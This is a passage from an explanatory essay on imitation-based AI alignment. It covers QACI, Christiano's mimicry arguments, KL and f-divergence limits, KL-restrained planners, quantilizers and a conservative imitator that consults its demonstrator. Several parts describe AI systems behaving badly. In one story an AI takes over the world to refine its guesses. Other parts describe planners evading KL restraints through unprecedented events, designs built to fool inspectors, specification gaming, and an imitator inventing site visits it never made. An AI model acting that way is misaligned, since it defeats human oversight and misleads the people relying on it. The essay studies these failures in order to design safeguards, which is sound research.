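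Leake's story of how QACI might succeed shows how much depends on the AI's early guesses. In the story, the AI soon works out that its goal depends on a human, and it scans that person. To improve its guesses, it also hacks the internet, takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers. Leake writes that it does all this "very carefully", but a critic asked why anyone should expect the AI to be careful.

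The answer was that an AI unsure of its goal can still guess that the human would hate a lot of damage. A small calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure that flooding the meadow is worth 1 point by the official's final standard, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it destroys something irreplaceable and costs 10. The expected value is

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-10)=-0.1$$

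so the software does better by leaving the meadow alone until it knows more. With a 5 per cent chance of the loss, the expected value would be 0.45 and it would go ahead. The caution therefore depends on the software already having roughly the right idea of what the official might consider a terrible loss. If it overlooks the possibility that she cares about the meadow's wildlife, it won't protect the wildlife. Uncertainty also gives it a reason to look for more computing power, which is what worried the critic in the first place.

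The critic concluded that anyone who could make this early stage safe had probably already solved most of the alignment problem. Someone else worried instead that the AI might be too cautious and do nothing forever. Leake accepts that the plan could fail by producing an AI that becomes aligned only after it has made good enough guesses, and hopes that engineers could check the guesses before releasing it.

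Running the definition in detail would also raise a moral problem. If a simulation of the official is accurate enough to have experiences, each query creates a person whose life ends with the simulated day. Leake replies that a properly built AI would care about its own computations as much as about the rest of the world, so it would avoid simulations that the official would condemn. It could also save the simulated people or recreate them later. This reply again assumes that the AI has guessed the official's values fairly well before it starts simulating her.

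Christiano later used a definition that stays closer to the real world. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. The report sketches a utility function that relies on the judgment of people in futures the AI predicts. These people go on living fairly ordinary lives and can leave the judgment to wiser successors. One advantage is that an AI acting in the world has to predict real people anyway, while it has no other use for predictions about someone who spends a million years in an imaginary room.

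### Whether the data pick out the right person

QACI also needs a rule for finding the official's file in a mathematical description of the universe. No such description comes with labels. Leake and Persson therefore consider all possible pairs of programs in which one program extracts the file from a state of the world and the other puts a different file in its place. Each pair gets a weight, which is roughly

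$$\text{weight}\;\propto\;\text{simplicity of the programs}\times\frac{\text{past shared with the real world}}{\text{running time}}$$

Suppose one pair reads the memory of the official's computer, and a contrived pair extracts the same data from the motion of air molecules in the next room. If the first pair is 1,000 times as probable under the simplicity measure, runs four times as fast, and produces hypothetical worlds that share three times as much of their past with the real one, it gets 12,000 times the weight. The rule also gives preference to the world-state closest in time, so that someone who copies the file later can't easily take the official's place.

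To identify the right universe, Leake and Persson add two large collections of data, one from before the question and one from after it. These might include the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a full explanation of the plan.

Finding the answer is harder than finding the question, since nobody knows in advance what the hypothetical answer contains. A program that is supposed to read the official's answer could make one up instead. Leake and Persson's definition therefore accepts only answers with a signature, a long string calculated from the answer and the question together. Calculating it must take more computing power than the reading programs or the AI have, but still be feasible for the people involved. Leake and Persson suggest that it might require a quantum computer while the AI has only ordinary ones. This is a demanding requirement, because the AI is supposed to become superintelligent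 and must never find an easier way to calculate the signature.

Even with these precautions, most attempts to locate the data will fail. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the mathematics, says the extraction would return "garbage" the great majority of the time. The hope is that the correct cases produce enough signal to outweigh the noise.

The simplest version of QACI can tolerate a huge amount of random error but very little error that consistently favours one option, because the final score is a weighted average over all the locations. Suppose only 1 per cent of the weight falls on the real official, who gives the meadow 0.8 and the gates 0.1. This puts the meadow ahead by 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.007. If the other 99 per cent falls on random scoring functions, they will favour the meadow about as often as the gates and largely cancel out, so the meadow wins.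 But if 1 per cent of the weight falls instead on a source that consistently gives the gates 1 and the meadow 0, the gates gain 0.01 and come out ahead by 0.003.

The hypothetical worlds may be poorly defined. Abram Demski asked what it means to say that the file contained different text, since a random file that happens to spell out an English request is a bizarre event, and a long chain of queries involves many such events. Leake answered that the mathematics always gives some result, though it might locate the wrong thing or insert the new question in an unintended way. Demski's concern was that the mathematics might be wrong. He wanted the AI to stay uncertain about how to reason about hypotheticals and defer to how people would want it to reason. Leake thought accuracy would be enough, and that building human intentions into this part of the system would be difficult and perhaps unnecessary.

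Both Christiano's construction and QACI also depend on a *prior*, the weights a reasoner gives to possible explanations before seeing any data. The simplicity measure above is part of such a prior. If the prior gives enough weight to worlds in which somebody else produced the data to influence the AI, the answers from those worlds would contain the kind of consistent error that doesn't cancel out. Leake, who posts under the name carado, has since called this malignancy in the prior "a strong crux" of designing goals for AI. As of April 2026, Leake's list of posts included no formalization of QACI newer than the one with Persson.

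## The view that imitation breaks down when it is not exact

An exact imitation of a person would be as safe as the person, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects anyone to build one soon. Christiano doubts that a close copy would keep most of that safety, because the "closest" copy can behave in a way that nobody wants. Yudkowsky also doubts it, because he thinks safety depends on how the copy differs from the person as well as on how much.

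### Objections that Christiano thinks he can meet

*Against mimicry* begins by defending the copycat, a machine that predicts what its user would do and does that, against some obvious objections. One is that the user is never in the machine's situation. The official has a telephone, a car and memories of the last flood, while her imitator has only a file. Christiano suggests imagining that she operates the machine by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as the machine's. The machine predicts what she will do given its own sensor readings, so anything she knows that it doesn't becomes part of the prediction problem.

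The user may also be bad at the task. For example, robots already make movements that a person controlling them with a joystick could not produce. To address this, Christiano would let the user work with an AI helper and train the new system to imitate the two together. Some people object that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problem the person is working on. Christiano replies that the predictor can use ordinary AI methods, such as a planning algorithm that helps work out which plan the user will choose.

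His answer about missing information has a drawback. Suppose the official visits each site before deciding on a drainage permit, and approves the fifty out of a hundred applications that are sound. If the files all look alike, an imitator that sees only the files can do no better than predict approval with probability 0.5. That prediction matches her overall approval rate exactly, but an imitator that acts on it will approve about fifty applications at random, and about twenty-five of those will be unsound. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025): self-driving cars don't perceive everything a human driver does, such as hand gestures at a junction.

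### The robot that always fails

The objection Christiano considers serious is that people and machines have different abilities. He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95 per cent of trials, but in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can imitate the person's failures almost exactly.

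Let *x* be the probability that the robot fails, so that it stacks slowly with probability 1 − *x*. The person never stacks slowly, so the KL divergence from the robot to the person is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{human})=x\ln\frac{x}{0.05}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{0}$$

This divergence is infinite unless *x* is 1. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms). By this measure, the best imitation of a person who nearly always succeeds is therefore a robot that always fails.

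The result doesn't depend on the infinity. Suppose the person stacks slowly in 0.1 per cent of trials, so that she collapses the pile fifty times as often as she stacks slowly. In general, the robot copies her relative frequencies among the things it can do, so the best *x* is 0.05/0.051, and the robot still fails about 98 per cent of the time.

Swapping the two distributions doesn't help. In the original example, KL(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person often stacks in three seconds and the robot never can. Another common measure, the *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome.

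| Robot's behaviour | KL(robot‖human) | Total variation distance | Chance of matching the human on a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | Infinite | 0.95 | 0.25% |
| Always stacks slowly | Infinite | 1.00 | 0% |

Under total variation, all robots that fail at least 5 per cent of the time score the same. Which robot counts as the best imitation therefore depends on the measure. The robot that people would want, which always stacks slowly, ranks last under total variation.

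Researchers have many other measures to choose from. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that several well-known training methods each minimise a different f-divergence, a large family that includes KL and total variation. The method in *f-GAIL* (2020) selects the divergence automatically. The choice can matter a lot. If the official sometimes routes an embankment north of the church and sometimes south, a crude imitator that minimises KL(official‖imitator) may spread its guesses over both routes and the church between them. One that minimises KL(imitator‖official) will tend to settle on one route, which is much better.

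For the robot, however, no f-divergence ever prefers slow stacking. Each one has a convex function φ, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The part of the divergence that the robot can change satisfies

$$(1-x)\,\varphi(0)+x\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.05}{x}\right)\;\ge\;\varphi(0.05)$$

The right-hand side is the value when *x* is 1. Other robots can tie with the one that always fails, but none can beat it, because these measures compare only how often each action occurs. Stacking the blocks slowly counts as something the person never does, just as throwing them out of the window would.

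A measure could account for how similar actions are, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. If similar actions are those with similar results, a slow stack is close to a fast one. But if timing is what counts, a collapse after two seconds is closer to a three-second success than a ten-second stack is, so the robot again scores better by failing.

Christiano concludes that we shouldn't even want a guarantee that the robot never does what its user wouldn't do, since the robot ought to do something the user never does. The most obvious alternative to imitation is to maximise either the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. He thinks this is sensible, but it may bring back the dangers that imitation was meant to avoid.

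Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study a modern version of the problem, which they call misspecification. Their learner cannot copy the expert everywhere, and neither more computation nor a better algorithm can remove the resulting error. The learner has to practise to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes seriously hurt its performance. In simulated movement tasks, it did better when it practised from situations it could reach itself, not only from the expert's.

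Their method also needs a class of possible rewards, which has to be chosen by someone with a rough idea of what matters. It then selects the behaviour whose worst shortfall against the expert, under any reward in the class, is smallest. If the only candidate reward is for a finished stack, the robot should stack slowly. If the class also includes a reward for finishing within five seconds, the worst shortfall is 0.95 whatever the robot does, so the method rates slow success and failure equally.

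### Whether good prediction is enough

Cohen was not convinced by the block example. Ideal prediction weighs many candidate models, as his household imitator does, and he could not see why a good approximation to it would fail to do what we want. With too little data or a poor approximation, the imitator may fail as the robot does, but otherwise it will learn whatever human abilities it is able to learn. He thought wanting the robot simply to get the task done amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

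His reply is strongest for the kind of imitator he had in mind, one that acts by typing. A computer can type anything a person can, so physical limits never stop it from doing what it predicts the person would do. Christiano's robot, however, might predict the person perfectly and still be physically unable to do what it predicts.

But typing has a similar problem. Suppose the official usually visits a site and then writes up what she found. Her imitator can't visit, but it can write "I walked the embankment this morning" and describe cracks it has made up. This may be an excellent imitation if judged only as text.

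Cohen's reply also relies on *realizability*, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models the learner can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to next-token prediction without this assumption. In next-token prediction, usually the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict each small piece of a text from the pieces before it. Earlier work had shown that, with realizability, the guarantee on the model's error need not get worse as texts get longer.

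When no available model matches the person exactly, the trained model's error can grow with the length of the text, even if one of the available models is a close match. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available model has a squared error of at most ε² on whole texts, while the trained model's squared error grows in proportion to ε² times the number of pieces in the text. If ε² is 0.0001 and the text has a thousand pieces, the trained model's squared error could be around 0.1, ignoring constant factors. They prove that no training method that adds up a separate loss for each piece can always avoid this growth. Another method can avoid it in principle but is impractical to compute.

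This limits Cohen's reply without refuting it. Errors have no room to build up in a one-word answer to a value query, but they can build up in a twenty-page assessment of the gates or in a long chain of reasoning before a short answer. The result concerns worst cases, so we can't use it to predict how badly any particular imitator of the official would do.

### Three ways to be nearly the same

In an exchange MIRI published, Yudkowsky asks how quickly the safety of exact imitation disappears as the copy gets worse. He tests three kinds of inexact imitation against the problem of hidden side effects, such as a cube-solving program secretly transmitting phone signals.

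The copy's outputs might differ only slightly from the person's, but Yudkowsky expects this to protect us very little if something clever chooses where the differences fall. A small change can still do a lot of harm. An assessment of the gates might match the official's in every word except a missing "not", and a few changed characters in a long program can add a serious flaw.

Yudkowsky also considers a copy that is the same person but slightly less clever, such as an imitation of Christiano whose only difference is an IQ five points lower. This copy would make more mistakes, but it would have no more wish to hide a transmitter than Christiano has, so Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee would be pretty good. Cohen's hope that a rough copy of a lazy, sensible person would also be lazy and sensible seems to assume errors of this kind.

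Yudkowsky adds the condition that we know for sure that this is the only difference. An ordinary test can't establish that. If the imitator agrees with the official on 97 of 100 permits, the score is the same whether the three disagreements come from carelessness or from a preference the official doesn't have.

Finally, people might be unable to tell the copy from the person. Yudkowsky thinks this standard removes the guarantee entirely, because the copy could have any harmful property that people can't detect. A program with a well-hidden transmitter would pass as easily as one without a transmitter. This is worrying because human inspection is one of the easiest tests to run.

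Christiano can't rely on perfect imitation, which Yudkowsky argues only an extremely powerful AI could learn. He therefore wants a smarter overseer, with some insight into how the imitator thinks, to detect whether an action has a harmful side effect. He also wants ways to find the situations in which the imitator is especially likely to cause harm. If someone convinced him that either task was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that his approach was doomed.

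### Meeting the machine halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano also proposes a partial fix for the block problem. If the robot can't copy the person's way of doing the task, the person can look for a way the robot can copy.

The procedure is a game with three players. Hugh is the person, Arthur is the AI that learns the task, and Eva is another AI that guesses which of them produced each attempt. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. They play until Eva can't tell them apart or one of the players is stuck.

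In the block-stacking example, Eva soon learns that anyone who finishes in three seconds is Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds. Arthur can't gain by knocking over the pile, since Hugh always finishes and a collapse would give Arthur away. So Arthur learns to stack slowly and can now match Hugh exactly.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, something the AI can't learn to do. Eva, whose job is to tell the two apart, learns that any player who collects a star is human. An AI trained to look human may then waste time chasing stars and score badly, even if it could match the human's score by other means. Under Christiano's proposal, the human looks at what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

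The method requires Eva to recognise success and Hugh to understand her judgments, through detailed feedback or explanations, well enough to adjust to them. The benefit is that nobody trains Arthur to bring about any result in the world. Only Hugh tries to get the task done, and he is very unlikely to choose a catastrophe. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, and the operators can reject it.

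The rounds take a lot of work, so in normal use the operators would carry out most of Arthur's actions without one. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, they would pause and give Hugh time to choose his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which action was whose. Arthur never knows in advance which decisions will lead to a round, so he should act each time as if a round will follow.

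The scheme's main limit is that Hugh and Arthur must have at least one way of doing the task in common. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will never learn to move at all, although both can move. Christiano admits that what they can both do may be much less than what either can do alone. Cohen thought that the scheme might combine the worst of imitation and approval-seeking, or at least do no better than imitation. It clearly does better than imitation with the blocks, but Yudkowsky's worry about inspection still applies, because Arthur can have any property that Eva fails to notice.

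Value queries raise a further difficulty, because making a person easier to imitate may change her answers. Hugh's tower of blocks is just as good if he builds it slowly, but the official may reach different decisions if she stops visiting farms and decides only on grounds that her imitator can find in the files. The imitator could then match her answers perfectly even though they no longer reflect what she would have wanted after seeing the farms.

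### Whether to model people at all

If an inexact model of a person is dangerous, another option is to build AI that doesn't model people. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for more research on this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in early 2019. They argue that to the extent that modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

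Their main argument concerns checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has learned to satisfy the inspectors. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

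Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is good, and that inspectors pass 90 per cent of good designs and 5 per cent of bad ones. A design that passes then has a 67 per cent chance of being good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors raises the pass rate for bad designs to 60 per cent, that chance falls to 14 per cent, although the inspectors are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A programming error that reversed an AI's goal would make an AI that cared only about puzzles bad at puzzles, but it could make one with an accurate model of human preferences pursue what people most want to avoid. A good model of people also makes them easier to manipulate, and if an AI cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. A detailed model might even be capable of suffering, or might contain a goal-directed process of its own, though Kumar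 and Garrabrant think the added risk of such a process is small.

They accept that avoiding human models is hard. It isn't clear how people would tell an AI without human models what to do, or how an AI that only proves theorems would make the future better. Even a transit problem contains information about the people who will use the trains.

Garrabrant later discussed the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). By then, he was mostly concerned with what people can detect inside an AI. He thought that twenty years of hard work might let us distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI models people to help them or to manipulate them.

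Shah was more optimistic about such oversight. He argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, so an AI could learn physics from human feedback without learning much about humans. Garrabrant replied that people who judge how the AI reasons, as well as its results, will reveal a lot about themselves, and Shah found this plausible. But Shah thought that giving up this kind of feedback could make AI less safe overall, and that approaches with very little human modelling were unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted some researchers to work on those approaches because so few did.

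A value query makes no sense without some model of the person, so the town can't follow the advice completely. It could still train its planning software on data about rivers and soil, leave out the official's decisions and her imitator's ratings, and have her judge the finished plans. Her approval would then be better evidence that a plan is good, though the town would give up searching for the plan she would like best. If the engineers kept adjusting the software until she approved, there would still be some pressure towards plans that merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than it would be in an AI that models her directly.

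## How accurate the imitation must be, and on which questions

If the town keeps using an imitator of its official, somebody has to decide when the imitator is accurate enough. Its average accuracy on past files is the easiest measure to get, but a high average can mislead for two reasons. A mistake early in a run of decisions can change all the later cases, and a search through many plans can pick out the few that the imitator misjudges.

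### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose an imitator makes a run of *T* = 100 linked decisions, and its average error rate is ε = 0.001 on the cases that the official's own choices lead to. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would average *T*ε = 0.1 mistakes per run, or one in every ten runs. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 upper bound, which allows for after-effects, is *T*²ε = 10 mistakes per run.

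A single early mistake can account for the whole difference. An average error rate of 0.001 over a hundred decisions could mean a 10 per cent chance of a mistake on the first decision and no risk on the rest. In one run out of ten, the imitator picks the embankment instead of the meadow. Every later case then involves the crowded flood plain behind the embankment, and the imitator may get all of them wrong. A hundred mistakes in one run out of ten average 10 per run, compared with about 5 if the same risk were spread evenly over the run.

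Ross and Bagnell also designed a training method that lowers the bound to *T*ε, but only where mistakes are more or less recoverable, as Cohen and colleagues note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measure recoverability by the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert's behaviour resumes immediately afterwards. Wrongly refusing a drainage permit does little harm, because the official would grant it a month later, but wrongly allowing houses on a flood plain does a great deal, whoever decides next. A later method called DAgger lets the learner make the decisions during training while the expert says what she would have done in each situation. The official could then teach the imitator how to handle a crowded flood plain, but in a real valley this would require the houses to have been built already.

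Foster and colleagues also asked whether the *T*² growth is inevitable without such help. The usual argument bounds how often the learner errs on a single decision, then multiplies that by the damage one error can do to the rest of the run. Neither bound can be tightened in general. But a learner can avoid the *T*² growth if its training scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice, as prediction training normally does, instead of counting wrong guesses. The logarithms for separate decisions add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so this training fits whole runs.

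Rohatgi and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of the Hellinger distance *D*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, here applied to whole runs. With *M* candidate models and *n* recorded runs, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

If someone scores each run between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most *D* below the expert's, however long the runs are. With a million candidates, about 3,700 recorded runs are enough to bring *D* down to 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, whether a run has ten decisions or ten thousand. This assumes that the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the run, as it would if the imitator learned a separate rule for each step.

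Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, and in the game it shrank slightly. Results from simple text-generation experiments were mostly similar, though less clear. In theory, when the expert's own choices are partly random and every decision adds to the score, growth with the square of the run's length (*T*²) can be unavoidable unless the imitator can recover from its mistakes.

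This should reassure the town only a little, because *n* in the formula counts independent runs, and the official's twelve years of linked decisions are closer to one run than to 3,700. The guarantee also requires the expert to be among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that without this condition, error can again grow with length. Asking the expert for corrections during training does not remove this growth if the method still adds up a separate loss for each step. For sequences made of only two symbols, Rohatgi and colleagues give a method that reduces the growth factor from *T* to about *T*/*K*, but it needs more computing as *K* rises. They also prove, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can do much better.

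### A million bad plans

Suppose the imitator wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. If a clerk asks about a randomly chosen bad plan, the imitator will be right 99.99 per cent of the time. But suppose the planning software screens a million bad plans and ten good ones, and sends the council everything the imitator approves. About 100 bad plans and at most ten good ones get through. A plan that reaches the council therefore has at least about a 91 per cent chance of being bad, even though the imitator's error rate on bad plans hasn't changed.

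The engineers could try to make the imitator more accurate. The imitator would have to approve fewer than about one bad plan in 100 million to have a 99 per cent chance of letting none of the million bad plans through. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the official would have to judge about 300 million bad plans without finding one wrong approval. This would take her roughly 570 years at one plan a minute, day and night.

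Even that calculation assumes that the software chooses its plans without regard to the imitator's answers. Software that learns from those answers will find the imitator's errors much sooner, and the test would provide little information about the plans it then submits.

### Keeping the search close to the imitator

One common restraint is to limit how far the planner's behaviour can diverge from the imitator's, measured as KL(planner‖imitator) summed over everything the planner does. If the imitator were exact, this would be a strong restraint, because giving any probability to something the official would never do would make the divergence infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that the restraint can fail when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner, one that considers every computable model of the official and favours simple ones that fit her record.

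The proof depends on events that have never happened. Suppose the river gauge has never shown more than six metres. One model describes an official who always refuses the gates. A second model adds a clause under which she does whatever the software's goal requires once the gauge passes six metres. Both models predict every existing file equally well, so only the second model's extra length counts against it. If the clause took 20 bits to write, the second model would keep at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the first one's weight.

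Someone who simply ran the imitator would almost never see that behaviour. A planner, however, can wait until the gauge passes six metres and then act as the second model predicts. This uses about 20 bits of its budget, once, and afterwards it can pursue its goal almost freely. In general the cost in bits is at most

$$\Delta=d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program for something, *U* is the planner's goal, *E* is the unprecedented event and *d* is a small constant. The last term is the cost of writing down a number made from the score *v* that the planner wants to reach and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far.

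More data about the official hardly helps, because the number of files the imitator has seen affects the bound only in that the simplest events eventually happen and stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also find that limiting total variation distance instead would work worse, even with a perfect imitation.

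They tried a small version of this with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been trained to please users. Their agent played a teacher, the unmodified model played the student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for cheerful replies from the student. The agent could diverge from the model by at most 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, or pieces of words. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student scored 0.5 out of 1 and, once both had fallen silent, the model predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

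A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt behaviour that the model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps giving empty replies in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably differed more from real people than from the model of them. Another language model rated the unmodified Mixtral a better teacher than the 20-nat agent in about 89 per cent of comparisons. The experiment used only a few training runs, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems were too weak to test the theorem directly. The results do show that a fairly tight budget can allow a simple behaviour that few people would call good teaching.

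### Choosing at random from the best

Another restraint is to stop the software from taking the highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

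Suppose the imitator drafts a million flood plans like those the official might draft. A hundred of them are disastrous, and the software's flawed score ranks those hundred highest.

| How the software chooses | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| At random from all the drafts | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% |
| At random from the top 0.01% | 100% |
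| The highest-scoring draft | 100% |

No draft can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If *D*(*a*) is the original probability of draft *a* and *c*(*a*) is its hidden cost, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution itself. Choosing from the top 1 per cent does at most a hundred times as much. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score. Software that looks for any good enough plan might settle on building a ruthless maximiser. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so, because people rarely build one and the plan would therefore seldom appear in the base distribution.

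However, the multiplier applies to how often the imitator drafts disasters, not how often the official does. If she would draft a disaster once in a billion plans and her imitator does so once in 10,000, choosing from the imitator's top 1 per cent can still produce a disaster once in a hundred. The multiplier can also compound when choices are made in sequence. Three successive choices from the top 10 per cent can make a disastrous sequence a thousand times as likely, whereas a single choice from the top 10 per cent of complete three-step plans can make it at most ten times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

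*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how good the effects left out of the score can be. Suppose half of the drafts have an unscored benefit of 100 and the other half have an unscored harm of 100. The benefits and harms cancel out on average, but the top 10 per cent of drafts by score could all be harmful. If the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

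Carey then compared quantilizers with imitators and reward maximisers in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was meant to stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward, and the maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks. Only one quantilizer, which chose from the top 1 per cent in the hopping task, clearly did better than plain imitation. In a pinball task, the only task where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. They had to learn from samples of human play, which adds errors that the theory leaves out.

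### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The restraints above limit the search without changing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead changes the imitator so that it underestimates the probability of every action and consults the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Like the imitator of Cohen's household, it weighs candidate models by how well they have predicted the demonstrator. It ranks them by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The number α controls caution, since a smaller α keeps more models. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any kept model gives:

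$$q(a)=\min_{\pi\in\text{kept}}\pi(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a q(a)$$

It takes action *a* with probability *q*(*a*), and with probability θ it asks the official to choose.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and they give the cheap meadow scheme approval probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0. With α = 0.05, the imitator drops the model with weight 0.01. It approves the scheme with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks the official with probability 0.1. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three models. It never approves the scheme on its own, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.7.

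In the travel-agent simulation, the models assigned one client's next recommendation at step 1,000 probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 0.11. A client would leave if the recommendations became more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. No client left, although the imitator consulted the agent only about 487 times per run.

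Cohen and colleagues prove several theorems about this imitator. Let *w* be the starting weight of the true demonstrator model and |*A*| the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 concerns consultation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\le s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Since the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep consulting with a fixed probability forever. Its requests become rarer, though they may never stop completely. By Theorem 2, the true model stays in the kept set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/*w*.

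Theorem 5 concerns bad events over a long run. Let *P* be the probability of some bad event within *t* steps if the official makes every decision. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays in the kept set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2s}{27P}-3\ln\ln\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}}$$

As *P* falls towards zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly, because *P* appears only inside logarithms.

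### What the theorems guarantee in the simulation

The travel agent can either recommend one of 16 combinations of four yes-or-no features or make no recommendation, which gives 17 possible actions. There are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with the same weight, *s* is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. Theorem 1 therefore does not rule out consulting the agent at every one of the 32,768 steps, although the imitator did so at about one step in 67.

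Theorem 5 is even further from being useful. Its bound falls below 1 only if the large bracket exceeds the cube root of *t*²*s*, about 6.2 × 10¹⁹, which requires *P* to be below roughly exp(−6.2 × 10¹⁹). But no course of events that can happen in the simulation has a probability below about exp(−235,000), since at each step the least likely client and the least likely recommendation together have a probability of 1/1,296. So the theorem puts no useful limit on anything the agent might do, however rarely she would do it. Raising α to one in a billion only raises the threshold to about exp(−6 × 10¹⁴), which is still far too small. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as *P* shrinks without limit and gives no safety margin for a run of realistic length.

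Two simpler consequences are much stronger. By Theorem 2, the imitator has only about a 5-in-a-billion chance of ever dropping the true model from the set. As long as the true model stays there, the imitator can't give an action a higher probability than the agent would. If a client always insists on a Michelin star and the agent always complies, the imitator will comply too.

For merely unlikely actions, the result depends on whether the decisions are linked. Counting both the imitator's own choices and those it refers to the demonstrator, an action's probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the demonstrator, and so at most double for a single decision. Over a long run in which each action affects what comes next, these factors multiply, and 487 expected consultations could in principle produce a factor of *e*⁴⁸⁷, or about 10²¹¹. The factors don't multiply across separate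 value queries. If the software asks about a million unrelated plans, the conservative imitator will on average approve no more bad ones by itself than the official would.

### The official must be among the candidates

These results all assume realizability, which means that one of the candidate models describes the official correctly. If none does, agreement between the models is little evidence of what she would do. Suppose every candidate describes an official who weighs money against farmland, and none describes an official who objects to flooding other people's villages. The models may then all predict that she would approve the gates, in which case θ is zero and the imitator never queries her.

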